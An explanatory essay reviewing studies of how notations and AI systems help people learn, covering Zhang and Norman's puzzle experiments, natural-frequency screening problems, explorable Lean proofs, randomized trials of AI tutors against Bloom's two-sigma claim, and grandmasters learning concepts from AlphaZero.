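| Errors | 1.4 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

With so few students, the difference between doughnuts and coffee could be due to chance, but the difference between oranges and coffee is fairly clear. Two further groups of 24 students gave similar results. Those who had to remember the three rules took 21.5 seconds per necessary move, compared with 9.0 for those with the coffee cups.

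Every error in the three-way comparison broke a rule that the student was supposed to remember. Zhang and Norman suggest that people who didn't have to keep checking rules in their heads had more working memory left for planning. The cups may also have helped students find a good strategy, which is to get the smallest object into its final place first. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games but only 11 of the 18 orange games.

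Afterward, few students could state the rules that the cups had enforced, though they had obeyed them perfectly. Someone who had played only with coffee cups would presumably still need to be told the rules before playing with oranges. An external representation can therefore more than double a person's speed at a task while teaching them little that they can use without it.

### A screening test in percentages and in people

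Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, studied the problem of estimating how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive screening test. In the problem, 1% of forty-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it.

In an earlier study that they cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. The correct calculation divides the chance of having cancer and testing positive by the total chance of testing positive:

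(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The answer is about 7.8%. The same problem is much easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone might come across them. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is about 7.8%.

In the second version, the writer has already done much of the reader's work by calculating that 9.6% of 990 is about 95. The reader only has to pick out two numbers and divide.

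With natural frequencies, people without statistical training used correct reasoning in up to half of their answers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also report that the share of physicians who came close to the right answer on the breast cancer problem rose from 8% to 46%. The average across later experiments is lower. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of studies and found success rates of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters of people still got the problem wrong.

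### Proofs that readers can try out

A person had to design the coffee cups and the frequency version of the screening problem, but AI systems can now build some representations on request. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) uses AI systems to turn a written proof into one that readers can try on numbers they choose.

One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. An AI coding agent first writes a Lean version of the proof that follows the written steps in order. A language model then links each written step to the matching Lean code. Lean evaluates each step for particular values of x, and the page inserts the results into short worked examples beside the text. If the reader moves a slider to x = 2, where x² − 1 is the prime 3, the page marks the steps that fail, which shows why the theorem needs x to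 be greater than 2. Clicking a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

Lean computes the numbers, and the language model writes the text around them. This partly addresses the worry about unverifiable simplifications, because a reader can check a step instead of trusting a summary.

Kambhamettu and colleagues compared explorable proofs with a written proof plus the chatbot Gemini. Sixteen computer science students spent 15 minutes with each tool, studying a different pair of theorems each time, and then answered questions from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the answers from 0 to 3. The average was 2.59 after the explorable proofs and 1.67 after the chatbot. An instructor also compared the students' descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those from students who had used explorable proofs in 78% of comparisons for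 one pair of theorems and 90% for the other.

One question came close to a transfer test. The students had studied a proof that adding 1 to the product of four consecutive whole numbers always gives a perfect square, and were asked how the theorem could be generalized. A typical answer after the explorable proof was, correctly, to change the spacing between the numbers and adjust the added constant to match. A typical answer after the chatbot kept the added 1, which works only for consecutive numbers.

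The instructor's preferences are harder to interpret. In the example printed in the paper, the instructor preferred a description that spells out the algebra to one that gives a correct outline in words, saying that students must learn to use precise notation. The explorable page shows worked algebra at every step, so some of this advantage may come from remembering more detail. But the students were no better at reordering scrambled proof steps, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorized more of the text.

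Speed may explain much of the benefit. Students tried about 11 examples on the explorable page but asked the chatbot only about three questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that the Lean proof makes trying an example so quick. They didn't measure retention or the ability to solve new problems, and they acknowledge that doing the substitutions by hand may be useful practice for a novice. An earlier project, e-Proofs, added visual annotations to proofs. Students liked it, but it didn't measurably improve their comprehension.

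So far, the method also suits only short proofs about numbers, of the kind found in introductory courses. In one of the study's proofs, the system recovered 19 of the 22 links between statements. The researchers had to revise their prompts several times to get some of the material right. They think the worst failure would be an incorrect worked example, because the connection to Lean might make readers believe it.

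### New words for machine concepts

All of these representations present ideas that people already have words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that AI systems also have concepts of their own and that people will need new words for them. They grant that a long description in ordinary language might be enough for any single concept. But if people had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", conversation would be slow, and nobody could form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

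Kim and colleagues' example, "machine good", is a word of this type. To make one, the researchers add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and the new word's list starts out meaning nothing. They then write requests containing the word and pair each with a better and a worse response. Training adjusts the new word's numbers until the model favors the better responses. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

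Hewitt and colleagues tried three new words on Gemma, a Google model. One stood for meeting a requested length. When test requests asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied without the new word but often did with it. Another word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word, the guesses varied much more.

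These two words convey human concepts to a machine, and only "machine good" conveys a machine's concept to humans. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses to requests for "extremely good" answers, in this new sense, scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The training included no requests with "not", so the word seems to combine with ordinary language.

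None of this tests whether a person understands the word. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish being able to refer to a concept from knowing what it means. A test could show people responses that Gemma rates as good and bad in this sense, then ask them to predict which of two unfamiliar responses it would rate higher. If they did better than people who had only read a description in plain English, they would have learned something from the word.

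### The cost of a private notation

An observation by Larkin and Simon lends weight to the objection that people with private notations will have trouble talking to each other. People learn to recognize things in a particular form, and they have to relearn a good deal when the form changes, even if the content stays the same. For example, someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters.

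AI could translate between private notations, since notations that contain the same information can be converted without loss. That might work well for reading papers, but it would help less when two people are arguing at a blackboard, or when one is looking for a mistake in the other's work. A translation error would also be hard to notice if each person could read only one of the notations.

A better compromise may be to personalize the examples but keep the symbols the same for everyone. Two readers of an explorable proof can try different numbers and follow different links, and still refer to the same steps when they discuss it. Kambhamettu and colleagues contrast this with the more radical position of the designer Bret Victor, who would bypass conventional mathematical notation altogether. Victor's approach might be better for a lone learner, but people in a field have to check and build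 on each other's work, so they need a representation they can all read.

New words for machine concepts have a similar problem when they are used with different models. The list of numbers behind "machine good" is specific to Gemma, so another model would need a different word for its concept of a good answer. People who had learned the first word might have to learn a new one when the model changed.

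### Whether one notation leads to the next

The experiments on people measured one-time gains from changing the notation. People solved one puzzle about 2.4 times faster with the coffee cups, and a second set of cups wouldn't repeat that gain. Arabic numerals give a similar gain over Roman ones. A Roman numeral needs about two symbols on average for each decimal digit, so multiplying symbol by symbol takes about four times as many products, whether the numbers are short or long.

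Some notations save more time as problems grow. In the pulley model, a problem twice as large would have roughly twice as many steps, each with a list twice as long to search, so the search would take about four times as long. With a diagram, the search time would only about double. But Amdahl's law applies here too, because the reader must still make every inference, even with a perfect diagram.

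To go further, a representation has to reduce the number of inferences. Larkin and Simon describe how experts do this. After working out from Newton's laws that a rope pulls equally hard on both sides of an ideal pulley, experts store the result as a single step instead of deriving it again each time. Later rules can build on that step, as lemmas build on lemmas. A good notation might also make the next discovery easier. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that mathematically equivalent versions of a law are "completely unequivalent when you are trying to guess new laws".

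This kind of compounding is plausible, and the history of mathematics has many apparent examples, but none of these experiments followed people from one notation to the next. Researchers could test it directly by teaching one group an idea in a new notation and another group the same idea in the old one, then measuring how long each group takes to learn a second idea that builds on the first. A gain in growth rate would require the first group's advantage to keep widening over several such steps.

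Practice time also limits how often new notations can help. If a notation takes 40 hours to learn and then doubles a person's working speed, the person breaks even only after another 40 hours of using it. If an AI system offered a better notation every week, someone who always switched could spend most of their time learning to read new notations.

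## Randomized trials of AI tutors and the two-sigma claim

Tutoring changes what students practice and how soon someone corrects their mistakes, but not the subject or its notation. It is fairly easy to study because researchers can randomly choose which students get a tutor and then give everyone the same test. Researchers had run dozens of these experiments on human tutors before chatbots existed, and one pair still influences what people expect from AI.

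### Where two standard deviations came from

In a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (sigmas) above students in a conventional class. A gain that large would move an average student ahead of about 98% of the class. Bloom's problem was to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well, and technologists have proposed computers as the solution ever since. In 2023 Sal Khan, founder of the teaching website Khan Academy, promoted its new AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

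Nearly all of Bloom's evidence for the two-sigma figure came from the dissertations of two of his PhD students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. The policy researcher Paul von Hippel read both for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* and found them better than he had expected. Anania and Burke randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to one of three kinds of teaching, and taught them probability or cartography for three weeks. On the final test, the tutored students outscored the conventional class by about two standard deviations.

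But the tutored students had received more than tutoring. Every student took a quiz at the end of each unit. Tutored students who scored below 80% in Anania's study, or 90% in Burke's, reviewed what they had missed and took a new quiz, then repeated the process if they still fell short. The conventional class never got a second quiz. Burke estimated that the review and retesting gave tutored students about an extra hour of teaching a week. Bloom wrote that they needed very little of this corrective work, but that is inconsistent with Anania's data. Her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three.

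A third group of students learned in a class but also got feedback and retests, which Bloom called mastery learning. They finished about 1.1 SD above the conventional class, which leaves about 0.9 SD for tutoring. That 0.9 SD includes the effect of special training, which Anania and Burke gave only to the tutors. The tutors also replaced the class, while most tutoring programs supplement one. A 1982 review by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had found tutoring about 50% more effective when it replaced a class than when it supplemented one.

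Average effects are lower than two standard deviations (SD) in reviews of many studies. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn estimated the effect of human tutors at about 0.79 SD. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had earlier found an average of 0.33 SD across 65 studies, only one of which reached 2 SD. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomized studies, none of which reached 2 SD, and found an average of 0.37 SD. That average fell to 0.29 SD in the 2024 version of their review.

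Even the smaller effects can be a large share of what students normally learn in a year. In Chicago high schools, tutors from Saga Education worked with two students at a time for 45 minutes a day and raised math scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. According to Education Next, this doubled or tripled the usual annual gain. If AI could do the same for everyone, the lag formula would give a delay of 1 to 1.6 doubling times, or about four to seven months if machine output doubles every 129 days.

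### Why narrow tests give larger effects

Suppose a tutor helps students with a three-week unit on probability. On a ten-question test of the unit, tutored students average eight correct answers and untutored students six. If the standard deviation (SD) is two questions, the effect is 1 SD. All the students also take a year-end exam with 100 questions, ten of them on probability. The tutored students still average two more correct answers, but scores on this exam vary much more because the other 90 questions reflect years of schooling. If the SD is 15 questions, the effect is only 0.13 SD, although the students learned the same amount.

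Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring effects averaged 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers had written themselves and 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones. Anania and Burke chose probability and cartography because the students knew nothing about them, which makes a large effect easier to get. A large effect is also easier to get in a short trial, which ends before students have had much time to forget.

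A narrow test can be the right one, for example when someone needs to understand one particular proof and wants to know whether a tutor helps with it. But a broad test is better evidence on whether people's understanding as a whole is growing faster.

### From single lessons to two school years

The largest well-known effect of an AI tutor comes from a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor, in random order. On tests right after the lessons, students scored 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations higher with the AI. The class was a demanding comparison because it was well designed and students worked through problems actively. But each test covered only one lesson, and the researchers had built the tutor for this course.

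*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, comes closer to a transfer test. When a student in one of five British schools got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before sending it. The human tutors approved about three-quarters of these messages with at most a tiny edit, and found factual errors in five of 3,617.

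When students retried the question, 93% succeeded after help from LearnLM, 91% after help from a human tutor and 65% after a hint. On the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the last one, the success rates were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% respectively. By a common conversion, LearnLM's lead is about 0.13 SD over human tutors and 0.23 SD over hints. The lead over human tutors could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.4 percentage points behind to 12.4 ahead. Tutors also rewrote or edited a quarter of LearnLM's messages, often to stop it from exasperating a student with more questions, so the result is for AI and a tutor together.

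Google's report *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini model that mostly asks questions and rarely gives solutions. A lottery chose 24 of 48 mathematics classes to use it in half of their lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. An outside organization wrote and ran the tests.

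The Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 SD ahead (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), so the true effect could be tiny or very large. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, dropout was unrelated to group assignment. However, the other classes had ordinary lessons without the devices or the work in pairs, so the trial can't isolate Gemini's effect.

Students who started out stronger gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of prior skill. If that trend is a straight line, a student one SD above average in prior skill gained about 0.45 SD, while a student one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

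*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates one part of AI tutoring, the choice of what to practice next. High school students in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. They all had the same chatbot and a bank of problems written with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software estimated how much each student knew from signals such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the next difficulty level from the best one.

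On a written exam with no devices, students with personalized sequences scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalized group spent more time on them and made more attempts. In Chung and colleagues' analysis, this extra effort accounts for essentially the whole gain. They caution that the trial didn't randomize effort, so it may not be the cause. If it is, personalization led students to work longer but didn't help them learn more per hour, and someone already working as hard as possible might gain little from it.

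*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest trial, which randomly chose grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Other grades continued with their usual mix of teacher-led work and practice software without an AI tutor. The program raised scores on a broad standardized test by about 0.06 SD per school year over the whole trial, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. For a student who took part for all of the second year, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD.

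That is about as much as Khan Academy achieves without AI. Students in the trial gained roughly 0.007 SD per hour of practice, while an earlier study of the site without Khanmigo found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. The scores are consistent with the AI tutor adding nothing, but the trial can't show exactly what it added because many students in the comparison grades were also using practice software.

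| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison | Test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 | Two lessons | Active-learning class | The lesson just taught | 0.73 to 1.3 |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 | May to June 2025 | Human tutors | First question on the next topic | About 0.13 |
| Google | 1,763 | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Curriculum test | 0.26 |
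| Chung and colleagues | 770 | Five months | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | Course exam | 0.15 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 | Two school years | Usual remedial sessions | Broad standardized test | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |

The effects are mostly smaller in trials that are longer and use broader tests, as the probability example would suggest. But the trials also use different comparisons, and outperforming another tutor is harder than outperforming an ordinary lesson. Five trials aren't enough to separate these causes.

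The reports also convert their results into years of schooling using different benchmarks, which makes them harder to compare. Google equates 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, using a benchmark for poorer countries in which a normal school year adds 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Chung and colleagues use a benchmark of 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, so their 0.15 SD becomes six to nine months. By Google's benchmark, it would be about nine to twelve months.

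### Students who don't ask

Khanmigo's small effect may reflect how students used it more than how well it teaches. Oreopoulos and Low had records of every message from 563 students in the second year. Almost all of them tried the tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it after only 17% of mistakes on exercises. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that keeps asking questions invites them.

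In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't send detectably more messages. Angel Chung, who led the Taipei trial, offers one explanation in the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*: learners often don't know what they haven't understood, so they can't work out what to ask.

Younger children used an AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. Of the children who had scheduled time to use it on their own, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never did. The average child used it for two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the provider recommends at least thirty. Other children, chosen at random, worked alongside a person who encouraged them and fixed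 technical problems but didn't teach reading. They used the tutor for one more minute a week in the first district and about four more in the second, and their reading scores didn't improve.

Students used the AI much more in the Sierra Leone trial, where 69% of those in Guided Learning classes reached the 12 hours that Google had requested, probably because their teachers had planned lessons around it. Another way to avoid low use by students is to give the AI to their tutors. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during online chats with elementary school students. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to nine points more likely if the tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings. Tutors with Tutor CoPilot were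 also more likely to ask students to explain their thinking.

Low use may be less of a problem for experts. Moshkovitz questioned Astra about the unique games proof without any encouragement, and she knew which guarantees to ask about. A motivated adult could therefore get more from an AI tutor than these schoolchildren did, though none of the trials tested mathematicians reading a hard proof.

### Students who let the AI do the work

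Heavy use of AI tutors can be worse than no use. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied 839 high school students in Turkey who practiced mathematics and then took an exam without AI. One group practiced with plain GPT-4, which would give them the answer. A second group used a version instructed to withhold answers and give teacher-designed hints. A third group had no AI.

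According to PsyPost, students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than students without AI, or about 0.19 SD. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used it as a "crutch". The tutoring version prevented this harm, but despite their higher practice scores, its users did no better on the exam than students without AI.

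Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect, even without special instructions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test right afterward. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though this result is less certain. The first figure may be too high, because students with AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules on that test. Leaving out everyone who admitted it lowers the effect to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules on the second test.

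The benefit seems to have depended on what students asked for, based on conversation logs. Students who mainly asked for explanations scored 0.34 SD higher than the students without AI on the first test and 0.24 SD higher a week later. Those who had the AI write for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 SD higher, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were slightly worse than average. This second group probably had fewer than ten students, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

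Experiments that randomly assign how students use AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, steering students toward explanations or hints raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam scores.

They also pooled 14 trials that compared students with AI to students without it and tested everyone unaided. The average effect was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of the trials were small, and results ranged from Bastani and colleagues' loss to a gain of 0.86 SD for engineering novices who followed a structured set of prompts. Some of the gains also show up on ordinary exams. In Nigeria, secondary school students who had practiced English with a chatbot did 0.21 SD better on their school's regular end-of-term exam.

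The average effect of 0.19 SD is smaller than the roughly 0.3 SD for human tutoring programs, but AI tutors are far cheaper. Khanmigo costs schools about $15 per student per year, compared with $3,500 to $4,300 for Saga's tutors. In most countries the realistic alternative to an AI tutor is no tutor, so even a modest effect could add a great deal to what people learn.

### Whether the advantage keeps growing

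Oreopoulos and Low tested students every term, so their trial is the best of these for telling a constant-factor gain from a growth-rate gain. Each term's estimate adjusts for students' scores at the start of that term and therefore measures only new learning. If students practice the same amount each term, the estimates should stay about the same under a constant-factor gain and rise over time under a growth-rate gain.

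The effects in the five terms were, in order, 0.005, 0.038, 0.013, 0.021 and 0.074 SD. The last is the largest, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Students also practiced about twice as much in the second year (10.8 hours, compared with 5.7), so any rise could equally be due to the extra practice, even if each hour helped no more than before.

Students moved up a grade between the two years, so some had the program twice and others only in the second year. Compared with students who never had it, the newcomers learned 0.219 SD more in the second year, while those having it again learned only 0.093 SD more. The gains seem to level off, but the analysis covers only 1,030 students and leaves out those who did well enough to leave remedial classes. The students who stayed for a second year may have been those the program helped least. Oreopoulos and Low call the result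 exploratory. They also couldn't tell whether the first year's gains had lasted through the summer, because those gains were so small.

An advantage can accumulate only if it lasts. In the undergraduate trial, the raw lead fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9 within a week, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the true advantage shrank.

The Tennessee result adds very little time in the lag formula. Education Next estimates that two SD is roughly five years of learning in middle and high school, or 0.4 SD a year. An extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD therefore means learning 15% to 20% faster, which delays any given shortfall by about a month if machine output doubles every 129 days. Students got this gain from about half an hour of practice a week, though, and more practice would presumably help more.

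None of these trials followed students through a long chain of topics to see whether each topic made the next easier. The Eedi trial measured only the step from one unit to the next. Its units come in sequences of five, each building on the last, so a larger trial on the same platform could check whether students with AI tutors pull further ahead between the first unit and the fifth.

Newer models might do better than the ones in these trials, which include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google switched to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial but didn't say in its report whether learning sped up. A more capable model can presumably give better explanations, but it is less obvious that it would get bored students to ask for them or stop students from copying answers.

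### Teaching what teachers already know

All of these trials taught settled material, such as school mathematics, introductory physics and beginners' Python. Teachers already understand these subjects and have explained them for decades, and the trials drew on that knowledge at nearly every stage. Eedi's platform gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, and experienced tutors could catch LearnLM's mistakes. Teaching assistants checked the practice problems in the Taipei trial, and teachers designed the hints in the Turkish one. People who knew the subject also wrote or checked the tests of what students had learned.

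The trials therefore show that AI can deliver existing explanations more cheaply, and sometimes in a better order or at a better moment. Teaching knowledge that only machines have is a different task. For the unique games proof, nobody has a list of common misconceptions, and very few people could check a tutor's messages or write a fair exam. A tutor for that proof would first have to find an explanation that people can follow. LearnLM's low error rate on school mathematics is weak evidence of how often it would get that explanation wrong.

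## Studies of people learning from machines that outperform them

Researchers can use board games to study whether people can learn things that no human teacher knows. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016. Many of the programs' moves contradict textbook advice, and researchers can measure whether people who study those moves play better afterward.

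### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many patterns inside the program's neural network nevertheless correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

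Before each move, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations and selects one. At every position along a continuation, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for another list, v, that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the state on the selected continuation and z⁻ the state on a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among all such lists, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero. The result is a candidate concept, because it measures something that the selected plans have more of than the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

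This produced many candidates that were already familiar, or that were useful in only one position. To remove those useful in only one position, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions exemplifying a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To remove the familiar ones, they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining.

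The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but does not link them to their scores. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the continuations AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

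| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a Black pawn into attacking it, then retreated to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

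Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what this concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmasters apparently learned to use an idea that neither they nor the researchers could put into words, which is more like acquiring a chunk than following an explanation.

The study had no control group. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, whatever concept the puzzles illustrated. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely to affect elite players, who already look for unobvious moves. In the test on the weaker AlphaZero, they controlled for the same problem by also training it on random positions. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a similar control by studying AlphaZero's solutions to random puzzles, though few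 people play at this level.

The numbers are also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is probably less certain than they report. The scoring may also miss some learning, however. Schut and colleagues note that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

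### A stricter test of teaching

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard for machines that teach. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains it, a weak learner gets better at a task by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates it so that people can use it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure this as

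effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score from self-study

where both groups study the same examples and then face new ones without help. The grandmaster study doesn't meet this standard, because nobody studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions.

Machine explanations can make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that machine explanations of a simple two-player game helped people only if the explanations fell within a "cognitive window". Outside it, people did worse than if they had studied alone. An explanation can fall outside the window when absorbing it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided.

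Experts had written the explanation templates in such studies, so Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. If the fault could be in any of eight places, the best test narrows it down to four, whatever the result, and scores 1. A test that separates one place from the other seven scores 0.54, because it usually rules out only that place.

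A program learned this halving strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models translated the rules into English and combined the translations into explanations. Three models graded the explanations, including two that had written some of them. The researchers chose from the top quarter, and had to choose carefully because some highly graded explanations ignored the structure of the circuit.

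They then compared 40 people who studied alone, 62 who also read the models' explanations and 42 who read short explanations by experts. Everyone took a test on circuits and on two related problems, finding a clog in a network of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups didn't differ reliably on any of the three topics, so even the experts' explanations had no clear effect on average.

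In a later analysis, Ai and colleagues looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Those given the experts' explanations scored about 1.1 SD higher on circuits than those who had studied alone, while the models' explanations gave no advantage. This result is tentative because a typical group had fewer than 20 people. There is stronger evidence that the AI graders failed. They preferred the models' explanations to templates from earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn.

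The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well explain better, though greater ability doesn't guarantee better teaching. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 118 people worked with a language model to figure out how to solve a problem, then carried out the solution alone. People tended to do better after working with models that scored higher on standard benchmarks, with large exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to train for.

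This weakens the case for a growth-rate gain from improving explainers, because that gain requires explanations to improve along with the models. Shi and colleagues' setup is also easier than a transfer test, because people worked on the problem they had just discussed. They could succeed by remembering the plan without understanding why it works.

### Teaching that depends on the learner

The grandmasters all learned from AlphaZero's printed calculations, regardless of what each had misunderstood. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond. Been Kim, who also worked on that paper, and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, which would go further because the model would adapt its teaching to an estimate of what each person knows. The person would also develop an understanding of the model.

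The model's picture of the person can be as simple as a note that they have never studied gravitational waves, or as detailed as an organized map of what they understand and where they are confused. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, a model can fill the gaps in someone's understanding only by luck or by explaining everything at length. The circuit study fits this argument, since the models wrote longer explanations than the experts did, and a brief explanation seemed to help only people who had started well.

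Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could partly stand in for human learners when researchers test such systems, but they still consider it critical to measure what people can do afterward. The AI graders failed in the circuit study, which is a reason to rely very little on such stand-ins. If researchers tune a system to satisfy simulated learners, its explanations might help only simulated learners.

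### Seventy years of professional Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's best move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move lost three percentage points.

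The quality of play barely changed for 66 years and then rose clearly. The analysis compares each player with themselves in other years, so the rise isn't just a result of stronger players replacing weaker ones.

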